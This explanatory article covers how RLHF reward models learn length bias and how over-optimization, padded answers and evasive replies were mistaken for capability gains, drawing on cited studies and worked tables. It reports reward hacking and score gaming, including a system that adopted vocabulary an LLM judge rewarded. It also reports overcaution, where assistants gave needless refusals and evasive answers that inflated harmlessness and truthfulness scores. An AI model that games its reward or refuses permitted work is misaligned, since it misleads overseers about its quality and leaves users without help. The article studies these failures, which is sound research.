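# How side effects of reward models were mistaken for gains in AI capability

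## What reward models learn and what counts as a false gain

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model that predicts the next word. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on judgments of its answers. People, or other models in their place, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns from these comparisons to predict which answer a judge would prefer. Developers use its predictions as scores and train the chat model to raise them. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the leading chat models have gone through some variant of it.

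Training with a reward model also makes answers longer, more hedged, more flattering or more alike. Since 2020, papers, leaderboards, companies and news reports have repeatedly presented such changes as signs of better models. The error usually starts with the limits of what a reward model can learn from comparisons.

### From comparisons to a score

In an early example from OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. Hired labelers read a post with two summaries and chose the better one, and the team released 64,832 of these comparisons. To build the reward model, the team copied an existing summarizer and added a final layer that outputs a single number for each post and summary.

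The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects that number to the labelers' choices. It gives each competitor a strength and predicts wins from the difference in strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

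A comparison records which answer a labeler preferred, but not why. If labelers prefer longer summaries somewhat more often, training will push the reward model to add points for length because doing so fits the data better, whether the labelers wanted the extra facts or were merely impressed by the extra words. The labels are also noisy. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

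### Training against the score

Once the reward model exists, developers train the chat model to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model as it was at the start. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers given by π, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under π and its probability under π₀. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as π favors answers that π₀ rarely gave. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π₀. Stiennon and colleagues include this penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto one type of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

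This objective has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training reweights the model's starting probabilities by the reward. A large β leaves the model almost unchanged, and as β shrinks, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, eliminated the separate reward model by rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of the best model. The reward equals β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses the difference between two answers' scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a reward model or reinforcement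 learning. Because DPO uses the same comparisons as RLHF, the chat model still learns a labeler's bias toward long answers. *Preference optimization* refers to both methods.

### Artifacts, false gains and the trouble with length

An *artifact* is a change in a model's answers that raises the reward or the vote without making the answers better at the task. It becomes a *false gain* when a paper, leaderboard, company or news report presents it as an improvement in the model. If a developer notices that training has made a model wordier and says so, the wordiness is an artifact but not a false gain. The same training run can produce both artifacts and real improvements, so the useful question is often how much of a reported gain is real.

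Length is an example of why artifacts are hard to recognize. When a user asks for a thorough explanation, the additional detail is part of what makes an answer good. In other cases, length is only correlated with quality. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a judge who favors length will often pick the more informative one, but a model that pads its answers adds words without adding information. Sometimes length only biases the judge, who prefers a padded answer to a short one with the same content, or even a wrong padded answer to a correct short one.

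The same feature can play all three roles because its role depends on the task and on the answers being compared. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious for a given collection of answers if true quality does not depend on it once the request and the answer's other features are known, so a feature that is spurious in one collection may not be in another.

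*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies language models that grade answers in place of people, and reports that correcting for length helps where the extra words carry no content. On SummEval, a set of machine summaries with human quality scores, length correlated with human score at 0.79, and the correction reduced recovery of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction also hurt slightly on a second dataset, Nectar, but the reference ranking there came from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail, so that result may show only that the two judges share a preference for detail. The SummEval result is harder to dismiss because people gave the scores.

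*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that length should make no difference to the reward *when correctness is held fixed*, which is a better goal than a reward model that ignores length altogether. Mathematics questions allow this test, since one can write the same correct answer in a line or in several hundred words and see whether the reward model still ranks it above a wrong answer. Most requests to a chat model can't be checked this way. Many different reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, and finding the right one takes outside evidence, not just more comparisons.

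### Three answers and a peak

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) uses a small example to show what happens when training strongly optimizes a reward that is mostly right. A model can give only three answers to a request, A, B and C, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It starts out giving A and B with probability 0.49 each and C with probability 0.02. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature on which C has the maximum score. The reward comes to 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C, so the worst answer gets a slightly higher reward than the best one.

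Nobody would notice this on the starting model's answers, where the reward model is excellent by the usual standards. C is so rare in those answers that reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, and the better of two different answers gets the higher reward 92% of the time.

The reweighting rule multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the three probabilities sum to one. Gans gives the starting quality and the limit as β goes to zero, and the values in between follow from the rule. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the trained model wins against the starting model, given a judge who always prefers the higher reward and splits ties evenly.

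| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean reward | Win rate | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 50% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 65% | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.619 | 74% | 0.862 |
| 0.0135 | 0.848 | 0.000 | 0.152 | 0.623 | 77% | 0.824 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.640 | 99% | 0.401 |

At first, training improves the model's answers. The good answer, A, has a reward 0.14 higher than the mediocre answer, B, and this gap is large enough to shift probability from B to A even when the penalty β is large. C's reward is only 0.02 higher than A's, so that gap has little effect until β falls nearly to 0.02. Probability then starts to shift toward C. Below a β of about 0.006, the model gives C more often than A, and quality ends far below where it started. *Over-optimization* means training so hard against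 an imperfect score that, as here, the score rises while real quality falls.

Mean reward must rise as β falls, whatever the true qualities are, because the rule always moves probability toward higher rewards. The reward column therefore cannot show where true quality peaks. The models at β = 0.1 and β = 0.0135 have the same true quality, but the first is short of the peak and the second is past it, and the second has the higher mean reward and win rate.

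If C's true quality were 0.95 instead of 0.4, every probability, reward and win rate in the table would stay the same, but quality would climb to 0.95 with no peak. No analysis of the reported numbers could therefore distinguish the two situations. Lamparth and colleagues prove a related result for attempts to correct a reward model's biases. A win rate helps only if it comes from a judge whose weaknesses differ from the reward model's. In the original example, a judge who saw true quality would prefer the last model in the table to the starting model about 1% of the time.

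### Measuring the curve

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen human preference fall as they kept optimizing their summarizer, but tracing the whole curve with human labelers would have cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy while recording the proxy and gold scores.

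They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

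reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

where a describes the early gain and b how fast the proxy's errors eat it up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, so the fit was a real prediction.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. In these runs, the KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

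They explain the falling part of the curve using the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it will learn that longer is always better, and optimization then pushes the chat model to lengths where this is no longer true. The team had seen this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers to requests that called for short ones.

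The design has one large gap, which the paper acknowledges. The gold score comes from a reward model, so the experiment can measure how far a proxy departs from its judge but not whether the judge is wrong about the task, as when a human labeler picks an answer that only looks right. A real training run has both errors, and anyone who treats the judge's preference as the truth will miss the second.

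Later work found the same curve in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes with DPO and two similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. Performance again rose and then fell as the models moved away from the starting model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well. With a weak penalty on that distance, the models often peaked only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. Penalizing length changed the curve but did not prevent overoptimization. The smallest models relied on length the most.

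*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest quality that optimization could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxies, but linear growth is clearly ruled out. In practice, M comparisons support optimization up to a KL divergence of about log M, and going further risks over-optimization. Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model as the chat model changes also slows the decline, but each round helps less, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

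Quality can fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a model trained to reason about legal questions. Between the 15th and the 45th of 476 training steps, the proxy reward improved from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and the answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. By contrast, a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no damage, because it still ranks the answers correctly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this example to argue that quality does not have to follow any particular curve when the score is imperfect. The curve depends on whether optimization favors the answers that the score gets wrong.

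### Four questions for a reported gain

A score can rise whether the model has improved, stayed the same or become worse. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the developers or reporters claimed, what measure they based the claim on, what else changed in the answers, and whether the gain remains when that other change is held constant.

Wahi reports on a production system that identified defects and explained its findings, with an LLM judge grading the explanations. After an automatic rewrite of the system's instructions, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The new instructions had made it adopt vocabulary that the judge graded highly.

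A gain is rarely entirely real or entirely false. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, their larger model's lead over ordinary supervised training shrank by about a third.

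## Longer answers and the first gains from human feedback, 2020 to 2023

The first papers on RLHF for language models measured success by how often people preferred the new answers to the old ones. In most of these projects, the answers also grew longer. Some teams measured the effect of length, while others only mentioned it. In 2023, university researchers analyzed the gain in reward and found that, on one widely used dataset, almost all of it depended on length.

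### What the early papers reported

OpenAI claimed that the models from its summarization project significantly outperformed both the human-written reference summaries and much larger models trained only to imitate such summaries. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's about 70% of the time. They preferred the summaries of an imitation-trained model ten times the size of the smaller RLHF model 43% of the time.

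Stiennon and colleagues expected length to be a problem, because judging which of two summaries is better depends partly on how much brevity is worth. They therefore kept only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The trained models still learned to write longer summaries, and the researchers warned that length could account for much of the improvement. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the larger model's summaries to the references by about five points, to roughly 65%, so most of that gain remained.

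The part of the gain that disappeared may still have had some value. The labelers also rated summaries separately for coverage, accuracy and coherence. The RLHF models beat the imitation-trained ones on all three, with the widest margin on coverage, which a few extra words can improve.

Another OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), instead asked labelers which of two summaries made better use of its length. Labelers judged a 100-token summary by how good it was for 100 tokens, even if the other summary had 200. Length then had no significant effect on their judgments.

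In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had a version of GPT-3 search the web and write answers with references. The best version generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred these answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and a second group preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The instructions for the first comparison, which were also used to collect the reward model's training data, listed five criteria in descending order of priority. Additional helpful information came third and irrelevant information came last, except in extreme cases. A reward model trained on such judgments would probably give longer answers higher scores.

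The WebGPT paper gives no figures for answer length and no length-controlled comparison, so its two preference rates don't show whether people preferred answers because they were longer. Padding cannot explain its results on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, because the team cut WebGPT's answers off at 50 tokens. People still judged 75% of them true, and 54% both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 without the browser. Web access may have contributed more to this result than the reward model did.

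### AlpacaFarm and the win over ChatGPT

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several methods of preference optimization on LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 example answers. Human judges preferred the result to Davinci003, an OpenAI model, 44% of the time. RLHF raised this win rate to 55%, and in the paper's analysis of outputs, the average answer grew from 278 to 637 characters.

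The abstract reports the gain in win rate but not the gain in length. The body of the paper is more careful. It considers whether the improvement came from better facts and reasoning or from style, and an appendix concludes that any improvement in faithfulness or knowledge is unclear. One example is the question "Who made Berlin?" The starting model replied in one sentence that the German people did. After RLHF on human preferences, the model wrote a paragraph that included a "Mayor Otto von Bismarck". A version trained on simulated preferences invented tribes who arrived around 2300 BC and a Roman conquest that renamed the city "Berlinium".

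People picked the longer of two answers 62% of the time in this project, and the LLM judges used in their place did so 64% of the time. Both also favored answers with lists. These rates mean that a model would probably gain votes by writing more, but they do not prove a bias, since the longer answers may have been better.

The 7-billion-parameter model's 55.1% win rate against Davinci003 was higher than ChatGPT's 52.9%, which Dubois and colleagues explained by a length limit in ChatGPT's prompt. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters so that they would fit into the LLM judges' input, and its answers averaged only 333. Without that instruction, and with a slightly different LLM judge, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the small model 44%. The second judge probably favored length too, so the true gap remains unknown, but the reversal shows that one line in a prompt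 could make a small open model appear to have overtaken the leading commercial chatbot.

However, length alone did not make people prefer an answer. LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning wrote the longest answers, averaging 950 characters, but people preferred them to Davinci003's only 6.5% of the time.

### Splitting the reward gain

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the reward gain would remain if one compared only answers of similar length. Earlier papers, they argue, had noticed the growth in length but largely dismissed it as a quirk of the training algorithm. (They count WebGPT among these papers, although Nakano and colleagues report no such growth.)

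The team used three sets of comparisons. The first was the 19,600 human judgments from the WebGPT project. The second, Stack, had 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counted as preferred. The third, RLCD, had 40,000 synthetic pairs in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them with an instruction to be, for example, unhelpful. For each dataset, the team trained a reward model and then ran RLHF on a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B.

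The researchers sorted the answers from before and after RLHF into buckets 20 tokens wide. Answers within a bucket have nearly the same length, so a rise in their average reward must come from something other than length. The researchers then averaged these rises, weighting each bucket by its total number of answers from before and after RLHF. The result is the *non-length reward gain*.

An invented example with 100 answers before training and 100 after shows the calculation.

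| Length in tokens | Answers before | Mean reward before | Answers after | Mean reward after | Gain within bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100–119 | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 120–139 | 10 | 1.0 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The mean reward over all answers rises from 0.25 to 0.80, a gain of 0.55. The three buckets hold 70, 60 and 70 answers in total, so the non-length gain is

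(70 · 0.2 + 60 · 0.1 + 70 · 0.0) / 200 = 0.10

or 18% of the whole. The other 0.45 comes from the move to longer answers. Half of the answers have shifted from the shortest bucket, where the reward averages 0.1 across the two periods, to the longest, where it averages 1.0, and 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45.

In the real experiments the split came out as follows.

| Dataset | Mean length before and after, in tokens | Reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
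|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The WebGPT figure is less precise than it looks. Training made the answers so much longer that few length buckets held answers from both before and after, and the method can only compare answers within the same bucket. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the answers closer to their original length. The reward on WebGPT then rose by only 0.20, and 15% of that gain was independent of length. The share was 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Length still accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, but the share independent of length on WebGPT is about a seventh rather than almost none. Singhal and colleagues write in their introduction that in two settings the improvements disappear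 among answers of similar length, which overstates the RLCD result in both sets of runs.

One explanation for Stack's better result is that its answers were already close to the maximum length the experiment allowed, so the model had little room to earn reward by writing more.

The method divides the gain in reward, not quality, between length and other causes. If a model writes a longer answer because it has added a useful fact, the calculation attributes the whole improvement to length. A low non-length share therefore shows that training raised the reward mainly through length, but not that readers gained nothing from the longer answers. One of the paper's samples is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet can separate. Before RLHF, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, but put the answer in a paragraph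 of partly dubious physics.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether. In its place they used the formula

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

which has its maximum of 1 when the answer is exactly L tokens long and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. This reward contains no information about what an answer says.

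As a comparison, the starting model also wrote eight answers to each request, and the longest was kept. LLM judges from AlpacaFarm compared each version with the starting model, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Each cell gives the win rate and, in brackets, the mean answer length in tokens.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
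| RLHF with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did as well as the learned one. With 500 requests per dataset, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the small differences between the second and third rows mean little. A paper that cited the win rates of 58%, 58% and 63% as evidence that its reward model had learned human preferences would have been wrong, because a formula that only counts tokens produces about the same win rates.

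The judges did not simply vote for the longer answer, either. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained on the length-only reward won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. That model also nearly matched standard RLHF, though its answers were half as long. Training on the length-only reward must therefore have changed the answers in some way besides making them longer.

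Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. The easiest way for a model to reach a target length is to repeat itself, but the starting model rarely does this, so the penalty discourages repetition more than it discourages added descriptive detail. Removing the penalty made answers much longer and less likely to win on WebGPT and RLCD, which fits this explanation, but it made almost no difference on Stack. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the team did not measure how descriptive the answers were.

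The judges are the other weak point, because they preferred longer answers 64% of the time in the AlpacaFarm project. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that this preference may have affected their win rates. The experiment therefore shows that this evaluation could not distinguish a learned reward from a length target. It did not test whether people would have preferred the longer answers or learned more from them.

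### Why the reward models learned length

The training data favored long answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models favored long answers much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same request, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

To find out how a small imbalance became a strong bias, the team followed each training comparison over several passes through the data and recorded how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. For most comparisons the gap stayed near zero, meaning the model had learned very little from them. Where the gap was large and positive, the preferred answer was mostly the longer one. When the model instead scored the rejected answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one too.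 Length was the one pattern the model could learn easily, and it applied that pattern even to comparisons where the shorter answer was preferred.

The WebGPT reward model had learned little beyond a preference for longer answers. It agreed with the human choice on 61.5% of new comparisons, only six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer. A reward model nearly twice the size was only marginally more accurate. Training with DPO also lengthened the answers on all three datasets, including from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

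Length bias depends, however, on what a reward model is trained to judge. Refusals are short and usually harmless, and when the team trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, the correlation between length and reward turned negative, at about −0.3, and RLHF did not lengthen the answers.

### What the first remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to balance the data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

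Stack was the exception. The reward model was again less accurate (62% instead of 70%), but the chat model trained on it still beat standard RLHF 57% of the time. Its answers were 148 tokens long, shorter than the starting model's. A preference for length cannot explain a win by much shorter answers, so this is the paper's best evidence that preference optimization can improve content. It also shows that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to its usefulness, since some of that accuracy may come from favoring longer answers.

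Singhal and colleagues also changed the reinforcement learning stage, but no single change worked on all three datasets (WebGPT, Stack and RLCD). On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training kept answers at 128 tokens instead of 230, and the resulting model won 49% of its comparisons with standard RLHF. Standard RLHF's extra 100 or so tokens per answer had therefore given it an advantage of about one percentage point, even with a judge that favors longer answers. Rescaling did worse on the other datasets, with win rates of 46% on Stack and 41% on RLCD. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward stopped rising.

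### Length correction in 2025 and 2026

Later methods try to remove the bias without losing what the reward model has learned about content. The method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) takes the least compute because it needs no retraining. It fits a smooth curve to a large batch of scored answers to estimate the average reward at each length, then subtracts that average from each answer's score, so that each answer is compared with others of its length. On RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers, the method raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models, compared with 2.2 points for a flat penalty per character. The effect on individual models ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of nine.

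In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases declined slightly. A fixed penalty per token is therefore too weak for short answers or too strong for long ones. Their method instead alternates between fitting this curve and retraining the reward model so that its scores no longer follow it.

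On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, this correction lowered the reward model's accuracy from 81% to 74% when people had preferred the longer answer and raised it from 57% to 66% when they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The corrected reward model then relabeled the comparisons for a DPO run, and the resulting chat model's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. Its win rate against the starting model, adjusted for length by a method that leaderboards also use, rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. It also followed instructions slightly better on IFEval, a separate benchmark, so these tests detected no loss of quality from the shorter answers.

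#### Removing padding or removing content

Both methods treat length as irrelevant to quality. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that true quality does not depend on length on average. Zhao and colleagues concede in their limitations section that this may be false, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that correcting for length in the same way on every question removes something people want. They compared an ordinary reward model on the WebGPT data with two corrected ones, one using balanced data and the other using ODIN. ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and trains the quality score to be uncorrelated with length. Both corrections lowered overall accuracy, from 62% to 59% with balancing and to 58% with ODIN. The error rate rose from 19% to about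 45% on questions where length matters, and fell from 64% to below 40% on the rest.

These error rates are weaker evidence than they appear. Bu and colleagues sorted the questions by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, without examining what each question called for. Any method that reduces the preference for length will make more errors where the longer answer was preferred, even if it removes nothing but bias. Zhao and colleagues make this point about their own results, noting that a model that ranked answers purely by length would be right every time the longer answer was preferred.

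The comparison of trained chat models is more informative. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model trained with ODIN won 26% of comparisons against the model trained without correction on length-sensitive questions and lost 40%, with the rest ties. On the other questions, it won 30% and lost 22%. If GPT-4o had simply favored longer answers on all questions, the shorter ones should have lost in both groups. The pattern suggests that uniform correction cut useful detail from some answers and padding from others, though GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers may have widened the loss. The SummEval result also supports this interpretation, since correcting for length made it harder to recover the summaries that people rated highest.

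Bu and colleagues' alternative also separates length from quality, but then adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the request. Length can therefore count in an answer's favor when a question calls for a thorough explanation, but counts little when the question is factual. This reward model was slightly more accurate than the uncorrected one, at 63%. The chat model trained on it wrote 228 tokens on average instead of 261, and won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. Bu and colleagues also report that in preliminary experiments the drift toward length did not appear with every model and dataset, so a correction can be unnecessary.

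#### Rewriting the training examples

A more direct way to separate length from content is to write pairs of answers that differ only in length or only in content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to be longer or shorter with the same meaning, and to be less informative or less accurate at the same length. If a reward model switches its choice when only the length changes, the original choice was due to length. They tested about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one, and for 47% of the pairs, the choice switched in the majority of tests. They had selected the pairs most likely to show the problem, so this figure does not apply to preference data in general.

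They then retrained the reward model on the rewritten pairs. The chat model trained with it raised its length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2 from 19% to 37%, while its answers shrank by almost half. A version trained with ODIN wrote answers about as short but won only 12%, less than the 17% of the model before RLHF. The comparison may be unfair to ODIN, because Kim and colleagues had rebuilt it on a small 3-billion-parameter model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, ODIN improved on the uncorrected reward model.

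It is less certain that Kim and colleagues' reward model learned to judge content. On pairs where people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25%, which shows a strong preference for length, to 49%, about what guessing would achieve. Its average on the first version of RewardBench was 50.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The correction had removed the length bias, but on these two tests the model had almost no ability to tell better answers from worse ones. These figures don't support the explanation that the chat model's win rate rose because the reward model recognized better content.

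## Evasive and hedged answers counted as safety or truthfulness, from 2021

A model can raise some scores by padding its answers and others by saying less. If a measure counts false or harmful statements but doesn't penalize useless answers, a model can avoid errors by declining to answer, so a more hesitant model looks more truthful or safer.

### Truthful answers that say nothing

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" or "I don't know" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues noted this problem, so they also rated whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raised.

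An invented example with 100 answerable questions shows why the second rating matters.

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | "No comment" | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Declines at random | 20 | 25 | 55 | 75% | 20% |
| Declines when unsure | 40 | 25 | 35 | 75% | 40% |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0% |

The version that declines at random outputs "no comment" for half of the questions the original answered. Its truthfulness rises by 25 points, although it has no added knowledge and gives half as many right answers. The version that declines when unsure has the same truthfulness, but it is a real improvement because it has dropped only wrong answers.

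Lin and colleagues prompted the largest version of GPT-3 to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Truthful answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, but answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. About nine tenths of the gain came from uninformative answers. The prompt still helped somewhat by reducing false answers from about 80% to 42%. The paper's abstract gives only the 58% figure, alongside 94% for a human. The figures for answers that were both truthful and informative, 21% and 87%, are in the body.

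The smallest version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 60 million parameters, answered 58.0% of the questions truthfully, level with the best GPT-3 result, but only 8.0% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

The abstract also reports that the largest models were generally the least truthful, but part of the small models' lead came from giving uninformative answers. From the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, the share of truthful answers fell from 37.0% to 20.4%, while the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%. In all four model families that Lin and colleagues tested, the largest version gave more truthful and informative answers than the smallest. The finding still holds, because the larger models made more false statements and also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where a model cannot gain by declining to answer.

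### Harmless answers that help nobody

Anthropic ran into the same problem when it trained an assistant to avoid harm. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of comparisons from crowdworkers. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the *more* harmful of the two. The reward model then learned to prefer the other reply.

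Early on, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. The harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while the helpfulness scores were still well inside it. Harmlessness was probably also easier to learn, because a model only has to recognize a risky request and reply with something like "I can't answer that."

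The method of collecting comparisons made the problem worse. Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the data contained hardly any examples of a good response to a harmful request. The models learned what to avoid, but not how to explain why a request was harmful or talk the user out of it, a skill the team called "hostage negotiation". Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

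The team described the excessive caution as a fault, so it was an artifact rather than a false gain. The harmlessness ratings in the same paper are more doubtful. Eight months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. For the new evaluation, they told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two equally harmless replies. Under these instructions, the assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over the one trained for helpfulness alone. Evasive replies had probably earned part of the earlier lead. However, Anthropic had also changed its supplier of workers and the starting point for training, and these changes may also have reduced the lead.

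A second result supports this interpretation. Late in training, harmlessness ratings declined for the assistant trained for both goals. These ratings penalized evasiveness, and the team suspects the assistant was becoming more evasive. Over the same training, an automatic score for how much harmful content a user could extract kept improving, but this score ignored evasiveness.

#### Training a model to explain its refusals

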